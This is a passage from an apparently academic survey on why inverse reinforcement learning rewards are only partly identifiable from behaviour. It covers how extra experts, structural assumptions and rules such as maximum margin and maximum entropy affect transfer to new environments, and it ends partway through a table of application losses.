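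For some changes, every reward in the feasible set gives the same prediction, whatever the transition probabilities. A subsidy of a fixed amount, such as a college tuition grant, adds the same numbers to every reward in the set and leaves the dynamics unchanged, so the rewards still differ only by shaping. The predictions also agree after an option is removed, if the consequences of the remaining options stay the same.

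Percentage changes are usually not safe. The agent in the two rooms may receive 1 for each step it starts in the warm room, or it may receive 1 for entering the warm room and lose 1 for leaving it. Both rewards explain its behaviour. Tripling the reward for moving from the cold room to the warm one changes nothing under the first reward, because that move earns 0. Under the second, an optimal agent would start going back and forth between the rooms, losing 1 each time it left the warm room and gaining 3 each time it came back.

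Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same pattern in a simulated market that firms can enter and leave. Economists who estimate such a model have to fix some of the payoffs, often by assuming that a firm has no fixed costs or that its assets have no scrap value when it leaves. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that setting the payoff of one option to zero is harmless in a model of one-off choices but not in a dynamic model. If firms do have fixed costs, assuming they are zero inflates the estimated profits, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values must also be too high to match the firms' choices. The estimated model fits the data perfectly, but it exaggerates the effect of subsidizing a percentage of entry costs, because it predicts that firms will repeatedly enter and leave to profit from the subsidy. Wrongly setting the scrap value to zero can even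 reverse the sign of the predicted effect.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also examined the problem in real data, using a model of American farmland in which owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land prices to estimate these costs and rejected that assumption. The two versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to an increase in the cost of replanting, which resembles the effect of a fertiliser tax. Rejecting the earlier version requires assuming that land prices measure what the land is worth to its owners, but the conflict between the predictions doesn't depend on that assumption.

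Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour. The effect of doubling all payoffs on behaviour is identified, but the effect on welfare depends on the level of the payoffs, which cannot be determined from the data. Many published predictions about new dynamics, however, are safer than the general result suggests. They concern conditions that agents cannot influence, such as the volatility of demand, and rely on a specific formula for how those conditions affect profits. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that such predictions are identified if the formula is correct.

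Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, drop the doubtful assumptions and calculate the range of predictions that fit the data. They re-examine a 2007 study of export subsidies, which found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. This ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original study's, but only if scrap values are the same in all circumstances. If they can vary, subsidies for starting to export may be the best of the three types studied.

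### The cost of requiring agreement

Whether any reward in the feasible set will do depends on what the reward is for. An imitation algorithm can return any of them, because they all lead to the right behaviour in the original environment. They may lead to different behaviour in a new environment, so it is unsafe to plan there with an arbitrary choice from the set. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) cites a 2016 experiment in which Finn, Levine and Abbeel ran into this problem when they tried to transfer a learned reward to a new environment. More data or stronger assumptions can sometimes make the remaining rewards agree, but the data may not be available and the assumptions may be false.

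The condition is also hard to check outside simple cases. For a small model with one kind of data, a short calculation can be enough. Kalouptsidi and colleagues took a well-known model of when a bus company replaces its engines, simplified it to two states, and checked whether the data determine how a 10% rise in replacement costs would affect the company's decisions. They do not, because a quantity that would have to be zero was 1.89. But a learner may have a few demonstrations from a nearly optimal driver, some comparisons between trajectories and a few more between policies. The theorems for single kinds of data do not describe the rewards that fit all of these at once.

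Even when a learner can check the condition, the result is only a yes or a no. One dissenting reward is enough for a no, however slight the disagreement. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a single choice between three actions and a feasible set of two rewards:

| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 − Δ |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 |

The first reward makes a₁ optimal and the second makes a₂ optimal, so the condition fails for any positive Δ. If Δ is 0.01, a learner that always takes a₁ loses nothing under the first reward and 0.01 under the second. If Δ is 1, the same learner could lose all the reward available under the second. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the loss, because the condition fails in both.

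## Shrinking the set with more data or stronger assumptions

If the rewards in a feasible set favour different behaviour in a new environment, a learner can try to remove some of them. Once the learner knows the agent's policy in the old environment, it needs either data from different conditions or an assumption that rules out part of the set in advance.

### Letting the learner choose the environment

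In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner who can experiment. The learner picks the transition probabilities on a fixed set of states, watches an optimal agent act, and then picks another environment. The agent's reward depends only on the state and stays the same across environments. The learner could be a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze, or an engineer who asks a driver to cross different kinds of terrain.

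No experiment can determine the scale of such a reward or whether a constant has been added to it, so Amin and Singh treat these differences as a choice of units. If two rewards differ in any other way, some experiment can distinguish them by the behaviour they produce. The exception is a constant reward, which fits the behaviour seen in every experiment, so the learner has to find the right reward only when the target is not constant.

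A learner that can freely choose the environments can recover the reward up to scale and shift in a logarithmic number of experiments. For example, suppose the learner already knows the best state, worth 1, and the worst, worth 0. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. If it stays, the state's reward is at least p. Each choice of p halves the range in which the reward can lie, and one environment can test all the states at once, so ten environments determine every reward to within a thousandth.

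A learner limited to a fixed list of environments can pick the most informative one at each stage. Amin and Singh prove that this greedy method is within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

### Two experts with the same reward

Most learners cannot redesign an environment, but some can observe two agents who share a reward and face different conditions. Cao and colleagues worked out when this is enough for soft-optimal agents. Two rewards that fit both agents' policies can differ only by a term that counts as potential shaping in both environments. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

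w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state s and action a

holds only when w₁ or w₂ is a constant function. Here E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in each environment. The two policies then determine the reward up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned this definition into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For each action a, they place I − γ₁P₁(a) and I − γ₂P₂(a) side by side, where P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, this gives a matrix with 2n columns. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. The rank cannot be 2n because constant functions always solve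 the equation. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, which is 2n − 1.

The two-room example is small enough to solve by hand. In the first environment, the door between the rooms always works. In the second, the door jams half the time, and when it does, an agent that tries to change rooms stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.5 in both. The table shows the shaping terms for a potential Φ in the first environment and a potential Ψ in the second.

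| Room and action | Working door | Jamming door |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, stay | −0.5Φ(cold) | −0.5Ψ(cold) |
| Cold, change rooms | 0.5Φ(warm) − Φ(cold) | 0.25Ψ(warm) − 0.75Ψ(cold) |
| Warm, stay | −0.5Φ(warm) | −0.5Ψ(warm) |
| Warm, change rooms | 0.5Φ(cold) − Φ(warm) | 0.25Ψ(cold) − 0.75Ψ(warm) |

If the two columns are equal, the rows for staying imply Φ = Ψ, and the rows for changing rooms then imply Φ(warm) = Φ(cold). Only constant solutions remain, so the rank is 3, as the condition requires.

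The earlier reward functions r, which rewards being in the warm room, and r′, which rewards entering it and penalises leaving, predict the same behaviour when the door works. They predict different behaviour when the door can jam, if r′ rewards and penalises attempts even when they fail. With λ = 1, a soft-optimal agent facing the jamming door then chooses the warm room 58% of the time under r and 66% under r′.

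Two agents in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient. With a working door and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent chooses the warm room 71% of the time under r, because it will receive more reward there at every later step. Under r′ it does so only 52% of the time, because an agent that has already entered must take a penalty for leaving before it can receive the entry reward again.

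Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a reward up to a constant from one soft-optimal agent, without a second, if the agent has a fixed horizon. The reward must also be the same at every step, the observer must know the payoff at the end, and the agent's possible routes must be varied enough. With no final payoff, only the immediate reward matters on the last step, so an agent in the two rooms picks each action half the time under r but chooses the warm room 73% of the time under r′.

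No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. No action can make the sun shine, so a reward for sunny days does not affect behaviour and cannot be inferred from it. But this gap may be harmless. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to two experts is safe to use in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states, where each expert faced a different mix of wind directions. After four experts, additional ones gave no new information, and the learned reward led to the optimal policy under a new mix of winds.

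They also studied a model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity. The matrix had rank 552, but determining the reward up to a constant required rank 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), observing two experts was enough to determine the weights exactly.

### When the learner knows the policies only approximately

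These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy perfectly. In practice, the learner has a limited number of demonstrations and can find only a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be very wrong even if the rank condition holds.

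Their example also has two states, which can again be a cold and a warm room. Both experts earn a reward of 1 for each step in the warm room and have a discount factor of 0.9. The first expert has a 75% chance of being in the cold room at the next step, whatever it does. The second expert has a 25% chance, except that one action in the cold room raises that chance by a small amount β.

The rank condition holds for any positive β. But the opposite reward, −1 for each step in the warm room, fits the first expert perfectly. If β is 0.01, it also fits the second almost perfectly, because that expert picks the unusual action about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under its opposite. Telling these apart with 95% reliability would take more than 100,000 observations of that choice. In a third environment, where the agent has more control over where it goes, planning with the opposite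 reward loses about 4.81, compared with the 10 that earning 1 at every step would be worth.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the dynamics are. In each environment, the shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a line or plane through the origin. Principal angles measure how far two subspaces point in different directions. The smallest angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The rank condition requires only that the second-smallest angle, θ₂, is above zero, but the size of the angle matters too. If each expert's regret under the learned reward is at most ε, the loss from planning with that reward in any environment is at most

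ε / (c · sin²(θ₂/2)),

where c depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. In the example, θ₂ shrinks towards zero with β.

A learner with only one expert needs the new dynamics to resemble the old ones. If the largest principal angle between them is small and the rewards are bounded, the loss in the new environment is also small.

The bounds are very loose. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound for two experts can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so it is useful only if the experts are extremely close to optimal under the learned reward. The angle was still informative in a test on a windy grid, where one expert faced a north wind, the other faced an east wind, and the learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the learned reward worked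 better under a south wind and on a calm grid with altered controls.

### Requesting the most informative data

When demonstrations are hard to obtain but environments are easy to change, a learner should choose carefully which environment to request each demonstration in. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily vary an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for soft-optimal experts whose reward is a weighted sum of known features.

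The method calculates how much the expert's policy in each environment would respond to small changes in the reward. A few demonstrations are enough to detect a change that strongly affects the policy, but no number of them can detect a change that has no effect on it. The learner requests the next demonstration in the environment that gives the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Because the calculation relies on an estimate of the reward, the learner first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn.

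After this warm-up, the largest loss across the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the list may have a further loss from parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal. More demonstrations cannot reduce that loss, but choosing a list of environments that reveal more of the reward could.

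Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states. They gave the learner 100 demonstrations and ten environments to choose from. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments.

| How the learner chose environments | All ten about equally different | Some much more different than others |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
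| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Using several environments mattered most when they were all about equally different, while choosing between them helped mainly when the differences were uneven. In a second test with 100 mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

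The warm-up made results worse in these tests, although the guarantee depends on it. The tests used small environments where the learner could compute optimal policies exactly, so they do not show how well the method would work with neural networks.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher who knows the target reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or stop the agent partway. If the teacher makes no errors, each kind of feedback places linear constraints on the reward.

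In a single environment with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the set the most, because the teacher can compare any two trajectories. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow it the most, because each one implies that the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as many alternatives. But no amount of feedback in one environment can determine the parts of the reward that matter only in another.

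The teaching method therefore selects environments before feedback. It lists every constraint that any feedback in the training environments could produce, and repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most remaining constraints. It then selects feedback within those environments the same way. Larian and colleagues generated 50 grid worlds and 50 mazes containing lava, and held out ten of each for testing. Rewards learned this way had zero regret in the new grid worlds and almost none in the new mazes. Rewards learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback had higher regret in both. In the lava mazes, random stops were more informative than random comparisons, because the stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, while most pairs of trajectories touched about the same amount of lava.

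These results indicate how little feedback can be enough under ideal conditions. A real learner would have to choose its questions without knowing the target reward, and people's answers would contain mistakes.

### Assuming that the reward depends only on the state

A learner with data from one environment can instead restrict the kind of reward it considers. A common restriction is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Shaping usually breaks this restriction, because a shaping term is independent of the action only if, in every state, all actions lead to the same expected potential. In the two-room example, staying and changing rooms lead to different rooms, so their potentials must be equal. The behaviour of a single soft-optimal agent then determines its reward up to a constant.

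Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this restriction into a practical algorithm. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and a classifier to distinguish the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. The classifier gives each step from s to s′ a score

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

and estimates the probability that the step came from the demonstrator as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π is the policy in training. Training alternates between the two, with the policy learning to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. The function h absorbs the shaping, and g is the learned reward. In a deterministic environment where the target reward depends only on the state, g equals the target up to a constant when training succeeds.

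Fu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. They disabled and shrank two of its legs, so it had to find a new way of moving. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl with the remaining legs and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. Copying the original policy scored −59 and did not move the robot forwards. In a maze where the researchers moved the wall between training and testing, the state-only version was the only one that reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could depend on the action encouraged the agent to follow the old route, which the wall now blocked.

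The guarantee also requires a condition on the environment that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other.

It fails, for example, if day always follows night and night always follows day. Adding c to the reward for every day and subtracting c/γ from the reward for every night has no effect on behaviour, because each night's loss cancels the previous day's gain. The learner cannot detect this change, but the change could alter the best policy in a new environment where the agent could skip the night.

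Cao and colleagues point out that decomposability is not sufficient, because an agent with only one available action reveals nothing about its reward, however well linked the states are. They prove that decomposability is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if the actions in each state vary enough to separate all the possible next states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes decomposable environments in which the algorithm fails to recover a transferable reward, and proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

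### Missing data and false assumptions

Many learners cannot obtain the data these methods need. A historical record may cover only one environment, and nobody can ask the people in it to act again under different conditions. Different experts may also have different rewards. Two drivers in different cities, for example, may have different priorities as well as different roads. Sometimes this problem is detectable because no single reward fits both drivers' policies.

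Economists often make the reward unique by fixing part of it in advance. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a convention, called an anchor, and studies how errors in the learned reward affect planning in a new environment. The usual approach estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so any error in the estimate carries over to the plan. The paper's coupled minimax method solves the equations for both environments together, which removes the main effect of that error, but errors from estimating the transition probabilities remain.

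Hao and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, with no treatment as the anchor. With 2,500 episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting treatment policy improved much less, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168. They do not try to show that the anchor is correct. If it is wrong, a better estimate only brings the learner closer to the wrong reward, as with the firms whose fixed costs economists wrongly set to zero.

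A false assumption can exclude the target reward and still fit the data perfectly. In the two rooms, a learner that assumes a state-only reward can reject that assumption if the agent chooses the warm room more often from one room than from the other. But if the target is r′, which rewards entering the warm room, the agent chooses the warm room 62% of the time from both. The learner then infers r, up to a constant, and predicts that a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, would choose the warm room 71% of the time, when the true figure is 52%. Without the assumption, the feasible set would have contained both rewards, which would have shown that the prediction was uncertain.

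## Rules that pick one reward from the set

A learning algorithm has to return a reward even when the feasible set contains many. Researchers have not agreed on how to choose one, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) observe in *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*. Some researchers look for the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrator's actions from the alternatives. Others fix part of the reward by convention or look for the simplest reward that explains the behaviour, and many leave the choice to the numerical optimiser. These rules can select different rewards for the same behaviour.

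### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell wanted to avoid the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they proposed choosing the reward that best distinguishes the observed policy from the others. Their rule finds the state reward R that maximises

Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − the highest Q(s, a) of any other action] − μ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over states. The observed policy π must be optimal under R, and no reward may exceed a fixed size.

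The first sum is the margin, the amount by which the demonstrator's action beats the next best one. Doubling the reward doubles the margin, so without a limit on the reward's size, the margin would have no maximum. The second sum penalises large rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a higher μ gives a simpler reward, one that is nonzero in few states.

A constant reward has a margin of zero, so it scores zero at best, and any reward whose margin exceeds its penalty scores higher. In the two-room example, where the agent always goes to the warm room and stays there, the margins add up to R(warm) − R(cold). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and μ is 0.5, the rule returns 1 for the warm room and −1 for the cold one. If μ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the margin and the rule returns zero for both rooms, the kind of solution it was meant to exclude.

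Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, required a larger margin over worse behaviour. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the elevation or vegetation at each point on a map. With w as the list of weights, the method minimises

½‖w‖² + C · ζ,

subject to the condition that, for every policy y,

return of the demonstration + ζ ≥ return of y + L(y).

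L(y) measures how far y departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. The slack ζ is the amount by which the reward misses the required margin, and C sets how heavily ζ is penalised. If a reward gives every policy the same return, ζ must be as large as the greatest possible L(y). Such a reward is allowed, but it incurs a large penalty when C is high.

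Ratliff and colleagues used this method to plan routes for outdoor robots. It learned one cost map from an example route that kept to the road and a different one from a route that kept out of sight. It then planned routes in the same two styles in another part of the map. They also proved a guarantee for a robot that plans on a series of maps and sees the teacher's route after each one. If some set of weights achieves the required margin on every map, the robot's average departure from the teacher's routes shrinks towards zero. The guarantee covers new environments only because the teacher keeps supplying demonstrations in them.

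Maximum margin suits imitation in the original environment, because when the demonstrator's action scores far above the others, a planner can make small errors in its Q-values and still choose it. The rule is a misleading measure of how much somebody cares, because it returns 1 and −1 for anyone who always goes to the warm room, whether they hate the cold or barely notice it. The penalty in the Ratliff method also pulls weights towards zero wherever the demonstrations give no information. Ratliff and colleagues suggest pulling them towards a prior guess instead, or adding known facts as constraints, such as that crossing one area loses at least twice as much reward as crossing another.

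### Maximum entropy

In a 2008 paper on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey instead proposed a rule for choosing between behaviours. Suppose a town has three routes to the station, two of which cross a bridge, and the records show only that half of a driver's trips cross a bridge. Any split of those trips between the two bridge routes fits the records. The rule is to choose the most random behaviour that fits, which here means taking each bridge route a quarter of the time and the third route half the time.

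The same solution gives a reward. If crossing a bridge has a reward of θ and each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, the two bridge routes together are as likely as the third route when 2exp(θ) = 1, so θ is about −0.69. But if each bridge also has a toll booth, the records determine only the combined reward of the bridge and the toll. The driver may dislike bridges, tolls or both, and these explanations predict the same trips unless a toll booth is removed.

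Maximising entropy therefore determines the prediction but not the reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe the same problem when a soft-optimal agent is fitted in the usual way, by maximising the likelihood of its actions. Every reward that differs from the target by potential shaping reaches the maximum. Lazzati and Metelli list the 2008 method among those in which the choice between tied rewards depends on the optimisation algorithm.

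In the two-button example, a soft-optimal agent presses left 73% of the time, and a learner stores four numbers, one for pressing each button and one for being in each room. Each step of gradient ascent on the likelihood raises the numbers for the left button and the prize room and lowers the other two, all by the same amount. If all four start at zero, the first pair ends at 0.25 and the second at −0.25. After somebody swaps the wiring, the numbers for each button and the room it leads to add up to zero, so the learner has no preference.

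If the four numbers start at random values, the learner usually prefers one button after the swap, but the demonstrations don't affect which one. Pressing left now earns the left-button and empty-room numbers, and training has raised one of these and lowered the other by the same amount. The two numbers earned by pressing right have also changed by equal and opposite amounts. The difference between the buttons is therefore the same as before training, so the random starting values determine which one the learner presses.

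### Normalisation and the log-policy reward

Economists usually make a reward unique by fixing the payoff of one action in each state. In the bus-engine replacement model that Kang describes, this action is replacing the engine, and its payoff is part of the model's specification.

Kang's proof shows how the convention works for a soft-optimal agent. Let a₀ be the fixed action, with a reward of zero. Its Q-value is then only the discounted value of the next state, and the formula for the agent's choice probabilities becomes

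V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − λ log π(a₀ | s),

where s′ is the state that follows a₀. The equation has exactly one bounded solution V, and V determines every other reward. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to any convention that fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy, such as making the rewards in each state sum to zero.

The log-policy reward, λ log π(a | s), is simpler still, because it sets V to zero in every state. The table shows these conventions applied to a soft-optimal agent in the two rooms, with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent chooses the warm room 62% of the time under all five rewards. The last column gives the prediction for a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.9.

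| Reward | Cold, stay | Cold, change rooms | Warm, stay | Warm, change rooms | Patient agent chooses warm room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r, 1 for each step in the warm room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| Staying fixed at zero (equals r′) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 52% |
| Changing rooms fixed at zero | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 65% |
| Rewards in each room sum to zero | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 62% |
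| Log-policy reward | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.97 | 62% |

Kang calls fixing one action's reward a normalisation, not a restriction, because any soft-optimal behaviour can be explained by some reward of this form. That holds for the behaviour in the data, but "staying earns nothing" and "changing rooms earns nothing" lead to different predictions about the patient agent, and no observation of the original agent can show which is right. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that evidence can sometimes support the convention. An outside option may in fact have no immediate reward, or a separate dataset may record the rewards a known policy earned.

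Any of these conventions works for comparing policies under the original dynamics and discount factor, so van der Laan and colleagues use the log-policy reward to estimate differences in return without first recovering the target reward. For example, an agent that starts in the cold room earns 1 more under r by always choosing the warm room than by never leaving. Under the log-policy reward, the returns are −0.95 and −1.95, so the difference is still 1.

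The log-policy reward is a poor choice for predicting behaviour under new conditions. Because the action probabilities sum to 1, a soft value of zero in every state is consistent with this reward, whatever the transition probabilities or discount factor. A soft-optimal agent that plans with this reward, using the same λ and actions, therefore repeats the old policy in every new environment. Copying the policy without learning a reward would give the same result.

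The log-policy reward appears in several other methods. Kang shows that the classifier score in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning converges to it when transitions are deterministic and training fully succeeds. The method can then separate the reward from the shaping only by assuming that the reward depends on the state alone. One way of averaging over the feasible set also produces the log-policy reward, and direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on people's comparisons, uses a closely related reward.

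### Few changes and few features

Shehab and colleagues look for the simplest reward that explains the behaviour. They study soft-optimal agents whose reward can change over time, such as an animal that explores, becomes thirsty and then goes home. If the reward can change at every step, the feasible set is even larger than it is for a fixed reward.

One rule chooses the reward that changes least often. The algorithm starts at the final step and works backwards to find the longest period that a single reward can explain, then repeats this for the steps before that period until it reaches the start. Taking the longest period each time gives the fewest changes. The reward chosen for a later period cannot make an earlier period's reward fit worse, because adding the same shaping term to every step of the earlier period offsets any difference in the values at its end.

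Their other rule assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few features that the learner does not know. If the rewards for each step form the columns of a matrix, the number of features is the matrix's rank. Minimising rank is computationally hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

They tested the first rule on a windy grid of 25 squares with 50 time steps and five changes of reward. It found all five changes when it had the agent's exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. It never found more changes than there were, so a small dataset makes the agent's motives look more stable than they are.

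For the second rule, the target reward combined preferences for a home square and a water square, in proportions that drifted over time. Shehab and colleagues learned a reward on the open grid and planned with it on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that tended to trap the agent. The table shows the log-likelihood that each resulting policy gave to the behaviour of an agent with the target reward. Values closer to zero are better.

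| Policy used on the new grid | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the target reward | −1.25 | −1.22 |
| Planned with the low-rank reward | −1.25 | −1.24 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.29 | −1.30 |
| Planned with an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.35 | −1.28 |
| Planned with a maximum-entropy reward that cannot change | −1.32 | −1.33 |

The low-rank reward transferred almost perfectly. Three of the four results for the other learned rewards were worse than keeping the old policy, so a badly chosen reward can be worse than none. But the target in this test consisted of two features, which is what the rule assumes. The results show that a correct assumption about simplicity is valuable, but not how often real preferences are simple in this way.

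### Rewards chosen for a purpose

Some rules choose a reward that is convenient for a particular job, such as training an agent quickly, without trying to guess the target. To speed up training, the designer can use potential shaping with the optimal values as the potential. In the two-room example, the optimal values under r are 1 in the cold room and 2 in the warm one, and the shaped reward is 0 for choosing the warm room and −0.5 for choosing the cold one. The agent no longer has to learn that moving now leads to warmth later, because the right action already has the highest immediate reward. Like other shaped rewards, this one is unreliable in a new environment.

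Other designers want a reward that people can read. In 2022, Jenner and Gleave proposed converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before inspecting it. This could help somebody who sees only the four negative numbers of the log-policy reward. Shaping turns them into r, which is zero in the cold room and one in the warm room and is easy to interpret as a liking for warmth. But r′ also has two zeros, and it looks like a liking for entering the warm room. No reward that explains this behaviour has more than two zeros, so counting zeros cannot decide between the two interpretations.

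In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues look for rewards that help an agent learn quickly and are easy to read because few of their values are non-zero. The rewards must also guarantee that an optimal policy is one the designer wants. Speed and readability often conflict, because frequent rewards give the agent more guidance but are harder to read.

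*Tiered Reward* describes the general problem as finding which reward functions efficiently express a desired behaviour. It cites 2010 work by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, who studied a version called the optimal reward problem, in which a designer with their own reward must choose one to give the agent. The best choice leads the agent to behaviour with the highest return under the designer's reward. An agent that could plan perfectly would need only the designer's reward, but a limited agent may do better with a different one.

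Suppose the designer's reward is r and the agent considers only its immediate reward. If the agent also receives r, both actions in the cold room earn it nothing, so it has no reason to leave. If it receives r′, it earns 1 for moving to the warm room and would lose 1 by leaving it, so it goes there and stays. The designer therefore gets the best possible return by giving the agent r′ instead of r.

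The optimal reward problem does not require the chosen reward to be in the feasible set. A reward of 1 for entering the warm room, 0.1 for staying there and 0 for everything else works equally well for this short-sighted agent. But a reward fitted to one agent's limitations can fail for a more capable agent. With the reward above, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would keep leaving the warm room to re-enter it, which lowers the designer's return from 2 to 1.33 if the agent starts in the warm room.

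### The swapped buttons

Maximum margin and the log-policy reward lead to different choices after the buttons are swapped. Suppose again that the agent presses left 73% of the time under the original wiring. A maximum-margin learner that treats pressing left as optimal, and limits state rewards to between −1 and 1, assigns 1 to the prize room and −1 to the empty room. After the swap, it presses right. The log-policy reward is −0.31 for pressing left, −1.31 for pressing right and 0 in both rooms, where the agent has only one action. A learner that plans with this reward still presses left after the swap.

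The maximum-margin learner loses all the available return if the target is r₁, which rewards pressing left, and the other learner loses it all if the target is r₂, which rewards being in the prize room. The advice also depends on details that might seem minor, such as whether the maximum-margin learner allows rewards for button presses as well as for rooms. If it does, it assigns 1 to the left button and the prize room and −1 to the right button and the empty room, so after the swap pressing either button earns a total of zero.

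These rules also don't limit how much the learner can lose. Suppose the target gives k + 1 for pressing left, −k for being in the prize room and 0 for everything else. With the original wiring, pressing left is worth 1 and pressing right is worth 0 for any k, so k doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. After the swap, pressing left is worth k + 1 and pressing right is worth −k, so a learner that presses right loses 2k + 1. If the target instead gives −k for pressing left and k + 1 for being in the prize room, a learner that presses left loses the same amount.

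Lazzati and Metelli criticise the common practice of planning with an arbitrary feasible reward as if it were the target, because doing so gives no estimate of the true loss. Limiting the size of rewards would cap the loss in the button example, but calculating the cap requires knowing where the buttons lead after the swap. Neither maximum margin nor the log-policy reward uses that information.

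## Measuring the loss a reward causes in a given application

A learner that knows where the buttons lead after the swap can calculate how much it would lose by making each choice under every reward in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli build a general framework on this calculation. They ask how much the learner could lose because the feasible rewards give different answers, rather than whether the answers differ.

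### Applications as losses

Lazzati and Metelli define an application as a set of things x that the learner could deploy and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad it would be to deploy x if r were the target reward. Depending on the application, x may be a policy, a number or a reward function. The table gives five of their examples.

| Application | What the learner deploys | Loss if r is the target |
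|---|---|---|
| Imitating a policy | A policy | The difference between the two policies' returns under r, in either direction |
| Planning under new dynamics | A policy | Its regret under r in the new environment |
| Constrained planning | A policy whose expected cost stays within a limit | How far its return falls below that of the best policy within the limit |
| Comparing two policies | A number | The error in that number as an estimate of the difference between their returns under r |
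| Recovering the reward | A reward function | Its distance from r, for example the Euclidean distance |

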